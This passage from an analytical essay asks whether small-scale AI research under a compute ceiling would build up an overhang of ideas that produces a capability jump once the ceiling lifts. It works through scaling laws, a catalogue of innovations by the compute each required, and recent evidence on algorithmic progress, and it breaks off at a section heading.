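# Small-scale AI research as an overhang when compute ceilings lift

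## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI model. A compute ceiling is a legal or agreed limit on how much compute one training run or experiment may use. Such ceilings are among the proposals for governing AI through the chips it runs on. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes rules that would require developers to report runs above a set size or have them monitored, and stricter rules that could forbid such runs.

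A compute ceiling limits large training runs but still allows smaller ones, so researchers can keep looking for better ways to train models. Some writers argue that the results would accumulate, untested at full size, until someone lifted or evaded the ceiling, and that AI capability would then jump. Capability that developers could reach quickly if a restriction went away is usually called an overhang. Some opponents of pauses in AI development think an overhang could make a pause worse than no pause. Sceptics reply that ideas from small experiments rarely work unchanged in large ones, so the overhang would be smaller than it seems. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well an idea from a small run works in a run a thousand times larger.

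### Compute, loss and algorithmic progress

Researchers count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.3. Training a language model adjusts a large set of numbers, called its parameters, so that the model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use the common rule of thumb that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

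Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main training stage. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.7.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from a model's size, data and compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and obtained

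loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where C is training compute in FLOP and 1.9 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The formula gives a loss of about 4.7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 4.2 at 10¹⁷. Developers use such laws to guess from cheap runs what an expensive one will achieve. The guess is only as good as the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods, architectures or data that gives a better model for the same compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that matching the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, took 700 times less training in 2026 than it did then. That is about two and a half times less each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites higher estimates,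 ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Which estimate is right matters a good deal, because over three years a rate of 3 compounds to 27 and a rate of 60 to 216,000.

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. An innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2 under the definition in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

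The gain may differ between a small run and a large one, so it helps to write it as a function. Let g(C) be the gain in a run that spends compute C with the new method; the old method would need g(C) × C to do as well. Gundlach and colleagues write a similar function, f, but index it by the old method's compute. If a new-method run of 10²¹ FLOP matches an old-method run of 10²² FLOP, then g(10²¹) and f(10²²) are both 10. Neither function has a value where the old method stops improving at a loss the new method can beat, because no finite amount of compute lets the old method catch up.

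Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods whose gain is 5 counts as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. In *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) defend the measure as a useful abstraction and note that major AI developers plan with it. They also concede that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses any difference between small and large scales.

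The distinction between scale-invariant and scale-dependent improvements is central to the overhang argument. An improvement is scale-invariant if its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every amount of compute, and scale-dependent if the gain grows or shrinks as compute rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a straight line that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute. A scale-invariant improvement shifts the whole line up, while a scale-dependent one changes its slope, so its benefit may be far bigger at a large compute budget than at a small one.

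### The five premises

With these terms, the argument comes to five premises. "Ideas" means improvements in methods, architectures or data.

1. Researchers can find useful ideas in runs below the ceiling.
2. The ideas accumulate while the ceiling stands.
3. The ideas transfer: what helped in small runs still helps in much larger ones.
4. The ceiling ends suddenly, or a developer evades it.
5. Developers can then apply the accumulated ideas quickly.

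Bostrom (2026) gives a recent version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In this scenario, work on chips and algorithms continues during a pause, and when the pause ends, "a massive compute and/or algorithm overhang" leads to more explosive and riskier advances than steady progress would have brought. People would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Bostrom lists this among more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong and gives no probability for it.

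Cunningham and colleagues point to a tension between the premises of accumulation and transfer, which makes them harder to believe together than separately. Researchers who expect small budgets for years have little reason to look for methods that pay off only in huge runs, and they couldn't test such a method if they thought of one. They would probably look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. A long ceiling would then produce plenty of ideas, but they would be suited to small compute budgets.

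Discovery also requires compute. Barnett notes that some innovations took large training runs to develop, so a compute ceiling that limits experiments may slow the discovery of new ideas.

Demand for ideas could also fall. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, predicts that a pause would reduce investment in research, chips and supporting tools, and that fewer people would enter the field. One commenter replied that this describes a thorough pause on AI research, which is unrealistic. The commenter argued that if only the largest runs were capped, nearly all other research would continue because existing models already earn money, and most of the overhang would remain. This is a good objection, because a narrow ceiling is easier to agree on than a halt to the whole field, and it would let small-scale research continue at close to its normal pace.

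### Chips and ideas

The better-known overhang comes from chips. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, assumes that the amount of computation a given sum buys will keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause the same money would buy 16 times as much, and after twenty years 256 times. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole increase for training. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, also concludes that a longer pause would have a greater effect, and that capabilities might jump almost overnight when it ended.

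A chip overhang can form without any new ideas. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer whose compute doubles every six months whether or not its research advances. After waiting a year, it has four times the compute and can follow its original research schedule, one year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan's developer uses the freed compute for safety research. A less patient developer could keep half its compute on capability research and finish sooner. If research speed rises with the square root of research compute, which is one case Gan considers, the equations imply that research that would have taken 18 months then takes a little over 11. The year's pause therefore delays the finish by only about five months, even though nobody learned anything about capability during it.

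An overhang of ideas is harder to measure than an overhang of chips. Inspectors can count chips, and a chip that does twice as many operations per second contributes about twice as much to a training run of any size. Nobody can count untested ideas this way, because the value of each depends on the run that uses it. Either overhang can also grow without the other. A treaty that stopped chip production but allowed research would let ideas build up without chips, and one that banned research on training methods but not chip production would do the opposite.

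### When a ceiling would lead to a jump

Zach Stein-Perlman's 2023 AI Impacts essay *Cruxes for overhang* considers this question for limits on training compute. He argues that rapid progress would follow such a limit if and only if two conditions hold: the policy ends suddenly or someone evades it, and progress can largely return to where it would have been. If the limit is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it makes no difference.

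Stein-Perlman describes two deliberately simple models of what happens when developers resume large runs after a pause. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve regardless of what developers do, and a developer that resumes soon rejoins it. A two-year pause then causes no lasting delay, and two years' worth of advances arrive together. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so everything after a two-year pause comes two years late. He puts the truth "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where."

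His reasons tend to support the slower model. Developers learn things from each large run that they need for the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a team that had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Large models also bring in revenue, attract investment and talented staff, produce data and speed up research. A developer held below the ceiling loses some of these benefits. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that many steps in research and engineering must happen in sequence, and that some may take nearly as long after a pause as they would have without it. This bears on the fifth premise more than on the others, because a team that has every idea it needs may still need months to find out why a run of unprecedented size keeps failing.

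Stein-Perlman also doubts that a ceiling would speed up the search for ideas. If developers could have made much more algorithmic progress, he asks, why were they not already making it? But the overhang argument doesn't require faster research. It is enough that research continues and that some of its results go unused until larger runs are possible. He allows for this in passing when he notes that larger scale unlocks some algorithmic improvements or makes them the best choice for the first time.

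A ceiling can end suddenly for several political reasons. The law behind it can expire, either on a set date or when a specified condition is met. Courts can strike the law down, or a government can repeal it after opinion changes or a rival country makes an unexpected advance. Developers can also evade a ceiling, but a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to evade than one of 10²⁰ because inspectors can detect the larger runs much more easily. Stein-Perlman thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable. He advises the designers of a ceiling to plan for what comes after it, ideally by auditing runs for safety or by raising the ceiling gradually.

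Belrose grants that a slow phase-out would shrink the overhang but expects it to solve only part of the problem, because the compute that developers may legally use would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have with no pause, and because governments may not manage a careful schedule. The objection about growth is arithmetically correct, since any route from a low ceiling back to the old trend has to be steeper than the trend. Governments can choose how much steeper if they keep control of the timetable.

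The ceiling may not be a mistake even if capabilities do jump when it lifts. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the time gained during a pause from the time lost in the rebound. Safety researchers end up with less time to study the most powerful systems only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would have moved through the same levels of capability without a pause. If that progress would have taken a couple of years without a pause, the rebound would have to finish within months, or perhaps a year.

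### The size of the jump

The size of the jump would follow from the definition of effective compute alone. Let C₀ be the ceiling and C₁ the compute of the largest run after it lifts. Let g(C) be the compute-equivalent gain, in a run of size C, from all the ideas researchers have accumulated since the ceiling took effect, measured against the methods in use on the day it took effect.

Suppose first that developers may use the new ideas below the ceiling. On the last day of the ceiling, the largest run has effective compute C₀ × g(C₀). Once the ceiling lifts, the largest run has C₁ × g(C₁). Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives

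jump = (C₁/C₀) × g(C₁)/g(C₀)

If the rules instead barred developers from using the ideas, the last run under the ceiling relied on the old methods, whose gain is 1 by definition. Its effective compute was just C₀, and

jump = (C₁/C₀) × g(C₁)

In both formulas, C₁/C₀ is the contribution of more compute, and the rest is the contribution of ideas. A scale-invariant idea that developers already use under the ceiling contributes nothing when the ceiling lifts, because its gain is already present in their models. If that gain is 5 at every scale, then g(C₁)/g(C₀) is 5/5, or 1.

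Algorithmic progress also weakens a compute ceiling in a way that differs from an overhang. As *The Closing Window* explains, it lets developers train ever more capable models below a fixed ceiling, so governments have to keep lowering the ceiling. Eventually a dangerous model might need so little compute that developers could train it on small clusters that nobody monitors. Ideas that developers already use in this way are not part of an overhang, which consists of ideas that go unused until the ceiling lifts.

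An idea enlarges the jump only if it was unused at the ceiling or gains value with compute. Rules may have barred its use, or developers may have left it untried, perhaps because each ceiling-sized run was too expensive to risk on a method that had worked only in tiny ones. In either case, the idea's full gain counts toward the jump when it is first used in a large run. An idea already in use enlarges the jump if its gain grows with compute, so that g(C₁) is greater than g(C₀). If its gain shrinks with compute, the ratio g(C₁)/g(C₀) falls below 1 and the jump is smaller than the increase in compute alone.

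Arguments about overhangs often don't separate progress already in use from progress that a pause holds back. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* supposed that over a three-year pause, chips would reach 64 times the performance per dollar and algorithms would improve at least as fast, and multiplied the two to get training runs 4,096 times larger. That may be a fair measure of all progress since the pause began, but the commenter also expected work on current models to continue during the pause. If developers use the better algorithms during that time, and the gains are scale-invariant, only the factor of 64 from chips arrives when the pause ends.

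Multiplying the gains from separate ideas does not give g. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time and then together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. Multiplying the gains from a list of promising small-scale results may therefore overstate the stock, even if all the ideas transfer.

The formulas also show that if a government raises the compute limit in stages, and developers are free to use the ideas throughout, the jumps multiply to the same total but each one is smaller. Developers also gain experience between jumps. If the ideas are barred, the gain from them arrives all at once when the ban ends, however slowly the compute limit rises, unless the government releases the ideas in stages as well.

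Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of an idea whose value grows with compute. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the training compute, and let capability equal min(A, T) × T. While A is larger than T, capability is T², and better algorithms don't raise it because there is too little compute to exploit them. If compute then rises tenfold and A is high enough, capability rises a hundredfold, and half of that increase on a logarithmic scale comes from previously unused algorithms. This is a pure overhang of ideas, but it assumes that someone found those algorithms before there was enough compute to exploit them.

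*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classes such ideas as compute-dependent advances, which help little or even make results worse at a small scale but bring large benefits with more compute. Researchers who tested one under a ceiling would have good reason to discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute hinder the discovery of scale-dependent ideas as well as their use. The ideas that would add most to the jump are therefore the hardest to recognise under a ceiling, and a developer might have to look for them after it has lifted, in runs that take time and money.

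## What small experiments can discover: 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

The overhang argument depends on researchers continuing to find useful ideas in runs below the compute ceiling for as long as it is in place. The closest evidence is historical. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of the methods already in large models, and counted how many of those methods a ceiling would have ruled out.

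### How Barnett built the catalogue

Barnett began with two open language models from 2024: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the most capable open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. Since both build on older models, Barnett also searched the reports on LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. The search covered only pretraining methods that one of the models used or that its developers cited as the inspiration for a change they made. It produced 36 innovations, including new kinds of layer, ways to clean text, low-precision arithmetic and schemes for spreading one model over many chips.

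For each innovation, Barnett added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it. The total includes ablations, which are runs that leave out one part of a method to see whether it matters. For the Transformer, the total was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Barnett also estimated hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta later used to train Llama 3.

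Some innovations need many chips but hardly any training. Nine of the 36 took negligible FLOP, and eight of those nine are faster ways of doing mathematically the same calculation. Because the output is identical, researchers don't have to train a model to learn whether such a method makes it worse, but they do need a large cluster to find out whether the method runs well. PTD-P, a scheme for splitting a model across chips, took almost no FLOP but used hardware equal to about 480 H100s, so a limit on hardware would have affected its development even though a limit on FLOP wouldn't have.

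### What a cap would have ruled out

Barnett treated an innovation as lost if its paper's total exceeded a hypothetical cap. A cap equal to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half the catalogue. A limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half of the innovations with a hardware estimate. Counting the entries at round numbers gives a fuller picture:

| Cap on a paper's total FLOP | Innovations that pass, of 36 | An example that passes | An example that fails |
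|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | Transformer (4.0 × 10¹⁹) | RMSNorm (1.4 × 10²⁰) |
| 10²¹ | 18 | FlashAttention (6.2 × 10²⁰) | Grouped-query attention (1.9 × 10²¹) |
| 10²² | 24 | 8-bit number formats (5.5 × 10²¹) | Tensor parallelism (7.0 × 10²²) |
| 10²³ | 29 | Llama 3 scaling laws (6.6 × 10²²) | Multi-head latent attention (1.6 × 10²³) |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | Multi-token prediction (3.9 × 10²³) | None |

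The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, going by Barnett's comparisons. A cap of 10²² FLOP, at least a thousand times lower, would still have allowed two-thirds of the innovations. These include the Transformer, AdamW (a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training) and FlashAttention, which speeds up attention, the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to one another. The cap would have excluded multi-head latent attention, which shrinks what a model must store about earlier tokens, and DeepSeekMoE, a version of mixture-of-experts. A mixture-of-experts network sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

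Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That seems right for the catalogue as a whole, but the dates of the innovations weaken the case for expecting small-scale research to stay productive. Of the 24 innovations from before September 2023, 21 would have been allowed under a cap of 10²² FLOP, compared with only three of the 12 from that month onward.

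Barnett's trend lines point the same way. Among innovations that took more than negligible FLOP, total FLOP grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible FLOP would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might slow progress, though it would still be only a hundredth to a tenth of the scale of 2025's frontier runs.

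The trends may overstate how much compute the newer ideas needed. Researchers tend to use the machines they have, and Barnett found that papers with more hardware also reported more FLOP. If its compute had been limited, a team with a thousand chips might have found multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, with far less than 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

### What the catalogue leaves out

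Barnett added up the compute of all the runs in a paper, but the ceilings considered here limit each run separately. A paper with fifty runs of 10²¹ FLOP would exceed a cap of 10²² FLOP on total compute but not on each run. The shares in the table are therefore too low for a per-run ceiling. Researchers might also have developed more of the innovations under each cap if they had been forced to use less compute.

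Other omissions make the research appear to have used less compute than it did. Papers seldom report failed experiments or early exploration, so the totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Each total also excludes the earlier work that an idea rests on, and often the later work that confirmed it at larger sizes. The 36 innovations don't include any that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic left unpublished, or any post-training methods. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about the ratio of reported to actual compute. This would help because nobody outside the companies can currently say whether failures double the compute behind an idea or multiply it by fifty.

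How the innovations were selected matters even more for the overhang argument. The catalogue includes only innovations that were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 or inspired something in them. It therefore shows that ideas from small runs can transfer, but it omits ideas that looked equally good in small runs and then failed. If researchers published 50 promising methods for every one that worked at scale, most of the methods stockpiled under a compute ceiling would be useless, and developers would have to find the good ones after the ceiling lifted.

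Two pairs of entries give a rough idea of how much compute such sorting takes. DeepSeek retested multi-token prediction with 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after another group had published it, and retested fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to supply missing text, with 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. Each test used less than 2% of the compute that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need. A developer could run many tests of that size, although they take time and a successful one doesn't guarantee that the idea will work in the final run.

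The count also gives every innovation equal weight, so SentencePiece, a tool for dividing text into tokens, counts as much as the Transformer. The finding that half of the innovations would still have been made under a compute cap therefore doesn't show that half of the progress would have been. Barnett proposes estimating each innovation's compute-equivalent gain in future work.

### DeepSeek and its restricted chips

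DeepSeek is often cited as an example of what a company can do with limited compute. US export controls restricted its access to high-end chips, and its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million hours on H800s. Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on the more powerful H100. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own work, though Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite themselves. Only one of the five, a method for spreading tokens evenly among experts, would have fit under a cap of 10²² FLOP, at 2.8 × 10²¹. The other four, including the two retests, took between 8.6 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³. Scarcity may well have pushed DeepSeek towards efficient methods, but the company didn't find most of these five in experiments small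 enough to fit under the cap. Export controls left it with fewer and weaker chips but didn't limit the compute it could use in any one run.

### Whether the largest advances came from small runs

A count of innovations could mislead if a few of them account for most of the progress, and Josephson argues that they do. Josephson's essay summarises *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a preprint written with four colleagues. The preprint separates compute-dependent advances from compute-independent ones, which help at small scale and continue to help as scale rises.

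The team classified methods partly by reading the literature on successive GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models, and partly by experiment. It trained a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and measured how much compute each method saved at equal loss. Three methods that the team considered compute-independent gave a combined gain of about 3.5x: layer normalisation, which keeps a network's signals in a steady range; rotary position embeddings, which encode the order of the tokens; and FlashAttention. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10x to 50x or more, and attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to them. That class consists almost entirely of the Transformer and its derivatives.

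A critic replied on an online forum that researchers first found the essay's three largest advances, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, with about 10¹⁹ FLOP each, some seven orders of magnitude below the frontier runs of the time. Multi-query attention reduces the memory attention needs when a model generates text. Barnett's estimate of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for every model in the original Transformer paper supports the critic's figure for that advance.

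The critic also raised a sound objection to the experiments. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method the team tested, and it didn't improve training loss. But its purpose is to make a trained model more efficient to run. The team didn't measure that efficiency, and engineers can calculate most of the gain in advance from the amount of memory involved. An experiment at a single model size also can't show how any gain varies with size, and Josephson acknowledges that the classification relied on the literature instead of tests at several scales.

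Much of the disagreement is over what "found" means. For the critic, researchers have found an idea when they first show that it works. Josephson writes about developing and validating an idea, which includes turning it into something a frontier developer will trust. The catalogue shows that these can take very different amounts of compute. If mixture-of-experts began at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, the version in DeepSeek-V3 took about 12,000 times as much. Grouped-query attention, the later relative of multi-query attention used in Llama 3, took about 200 times the critic's figure for multi-query attention.

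The two sides also use different tests of whether an advance depends on compute. Josephson defines a compute-dependent advance as one that brings little or no benefit at small scale. The Transformer doesn't fit this definition, because its inventors saw a clear benefit in small runs. It does count as a scale-dependent improvement, because its advantage over older networks grows with compute. An idea can therefore be easy to discover below a compute ceiling and still be worth much more above it, and the overhang argument depends on such ideas.

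It is less clear how many ideas have both properties. The critic concedes that three famous advances are an unrepresentative sample, because a large effect is easier to notice early and more likely to show up across a wide range of scales. The critic also thinks it plausible that current developers' unpublished methods are harder to predict from small runs. It therefore matters whether researchers can tell from a series of small runs that a gain will grow, because they could then store the idea without first seeing its full benefit.

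### Whether discovery slows when compute growth slows

Even if the best ideas start in small experiments, researchers may need more compute each year to keep finding them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses that view to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

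In their model, capability depends on effective compute, and the quality of algorithms, A, improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments and β and λ are positive constants. When β is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Whatever the constants are, the percentage growth of A eventually settles at λ/β times the percentage growth of E. If the growth of experimental compute halves, so does the growth of algorithmic quality. If experimental compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

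Whitfill and colleagues derive from this that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. They then apply OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, systems that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

Their evidence supports the part of the model that describes how capability depends on training compute. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope explains about 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training. The team calls this evidence limited and not decisive. The model also assumes a link from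 experiments to new algorithms, which the history of the field can't easily test because compute and algorithms improved together throughout.

Tom Davidson disputes this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which asks how fast research could go if AI systems supplied unlimited intellectual labour while compute stayed fixed. Economists often model such cases with a formula in which a parameter, ρ, determines how far two inputs can replace each other. If ρ is negative and labour and compute have equal weight, progress can speed up by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). This maximum is about 6 for a ρ of −0.4, which one estimate for US manufacturing implies, and 32 for a ρ of −0.2.

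Davidson thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would hold research back only late in such an acceleration. One reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Davidson also answers the possible objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, noting that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years. The number of such experiments the world could run therefore fell considerably, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

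Josephson calls this a fair point but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments became smaller relative to the largest runs but larger in absolute terms, and a compute ceiling would impose an absolute limit. At 40% of their peak speed, 100 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about three days. The past decade shows that researchers can work well far below the frontier, but not that they could do so for years while the permitted size of a run stayed the same.

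A ceiling on run size also needn't reduce total research compute, which is what the formulas above describe. Companies could fill their data centres with experiments just below the limit. If they did lose compute, the forum critic of Josephson's essay roughly estimates that the same human researchers with a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, assuming that research speed rises with the square root of compute or slightly more slowly. If that estimate is anywhere near right, researchers under a ceiling would still produce a substantial number of new ideas, but more slowly.

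### How fast ideas accumulate in 2026

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model, of 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. By April the official history credited four records to AI agents. At least one of the discoveries, an optimizer called Muon, has since been used to train much larger models. The factor of 31 isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because it measures time and includes gains from code that keeps the chips busier. The contest also rewards tricks that suit one small model and one target loss.

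AI agents could speed up this kind of work, since a run that lasts minutes gives an agent quick feedback and takes little compute to repeat. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The company's coding agent, Codex, also contributed to insights about pretraining. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson reads METR's November study of Anthropic as evidence that AI already speeds up AI research more than he had expected. He is less sure that research would keep accelerating if compute were held fixed.

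Others doubt that agents explain the speed-up. In a recent comment on the running forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning (training by reward) a year later. In that case, the acceleration is weak evidence of how many ideas agents can find.

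Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better data and better training recipes. They trained models on different combinations of publicly known recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. The two hardly interacted, and a formula that added their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues, who measured pretraining loss instead of benchmark scores, estimated a somewhat higher rate of 2.5-fold a year.

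This looks encouraging for research under a ceiling, because a team can compare many ways of filtering text in small runs. Patel and Han mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error. But they also give reasons to doubt that the factor of 12 would hold at larger scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which hurts its performance. If the gain shrinks with scale, it would add less to a jump than expected from the small runs.

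Patel and Han think the modest figure for model improvements understates their value. Much of that research has made large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. This work is of little use for a model that fits comfortably on a few chips, so researchers under a compute ceiling would probably do less of it.

### OpenAI's loss record

Recent evidence also comes from large-scale training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models hadn't trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Huxiu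 gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

We can't tell from the available evidence how much of the improvement came from better ideas and how much from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would still like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two other concerns, that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted the curve and that its shape may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also says the code sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and a sevenfold change in slope is a lot to attribute to measurement error.

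A faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean a faster rise in capability, either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note, says two general indices of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Capability can also rise while loss stays the same. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes more generally that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A record of pretraining loss would therefore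 not show ideas that researchers accumulated in reinforcement learning.

One explanation of the break in the curve closely resembles an overhang. In a pseudonymous forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) starts from the common belief that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used chips that were already available for a larger run. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the explanation to beat. It fits the flat stretch that Mowshowitz sees in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the large improvement that followed.

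If gw is right, a developer can accumulate ideas while its large runs stall and put many of them to use within months. That would support the premises about accumulation and quick application, even though no law or treaty was involved. But OpenAI's researchers weren't limited to small runs in those years. They trained GPT-4.5, which was larger than its predecessors, and had enough compute to try promising methods at sizes that a strict ceiling would forbid. The ideas that went into Spud had probably passed tests at those sizes, whereas ideas accumulated under a ceiling of 10²² FLOP would not have.

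## A scaling law fitted on small models: from Kaplan to Chinchilla

Developers who had spent years under a compute ceiling would have to plan their first large training run from the results of small ones. AI developers have already made one expensive mistake by planning this way. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule, based mostly on small models, for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, until DeepMind showed in 2022 that such models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

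### How a scaling law divides compute

Training compute is about 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, so doubling the model's size at a fixed budget halves the text it can train on. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't learn much of what the text contains and one that is too large trains on too little text.

To find that point, a team picks a compute budget, say 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trains models of several sizes, using the full budget for each. Plotted against model size, the final losses form a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point gives the best size for that budget. The team repeats this at other budgets and plots the best size against compute, C, on logarithmic scales. If the points lie on a straight line with slope a, the best size grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^(1−a). The team then extends the line to the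 budget of the planned run and reads off the size.

A small error in the slope leads to a large error in the planned model size at much larger budgets. If the fitted line is correct at budget C₀ but its slope is too high by 0.23, the model size it gives for budget C is too large by a factor of (C/C₀)^0.23.

### Two laws

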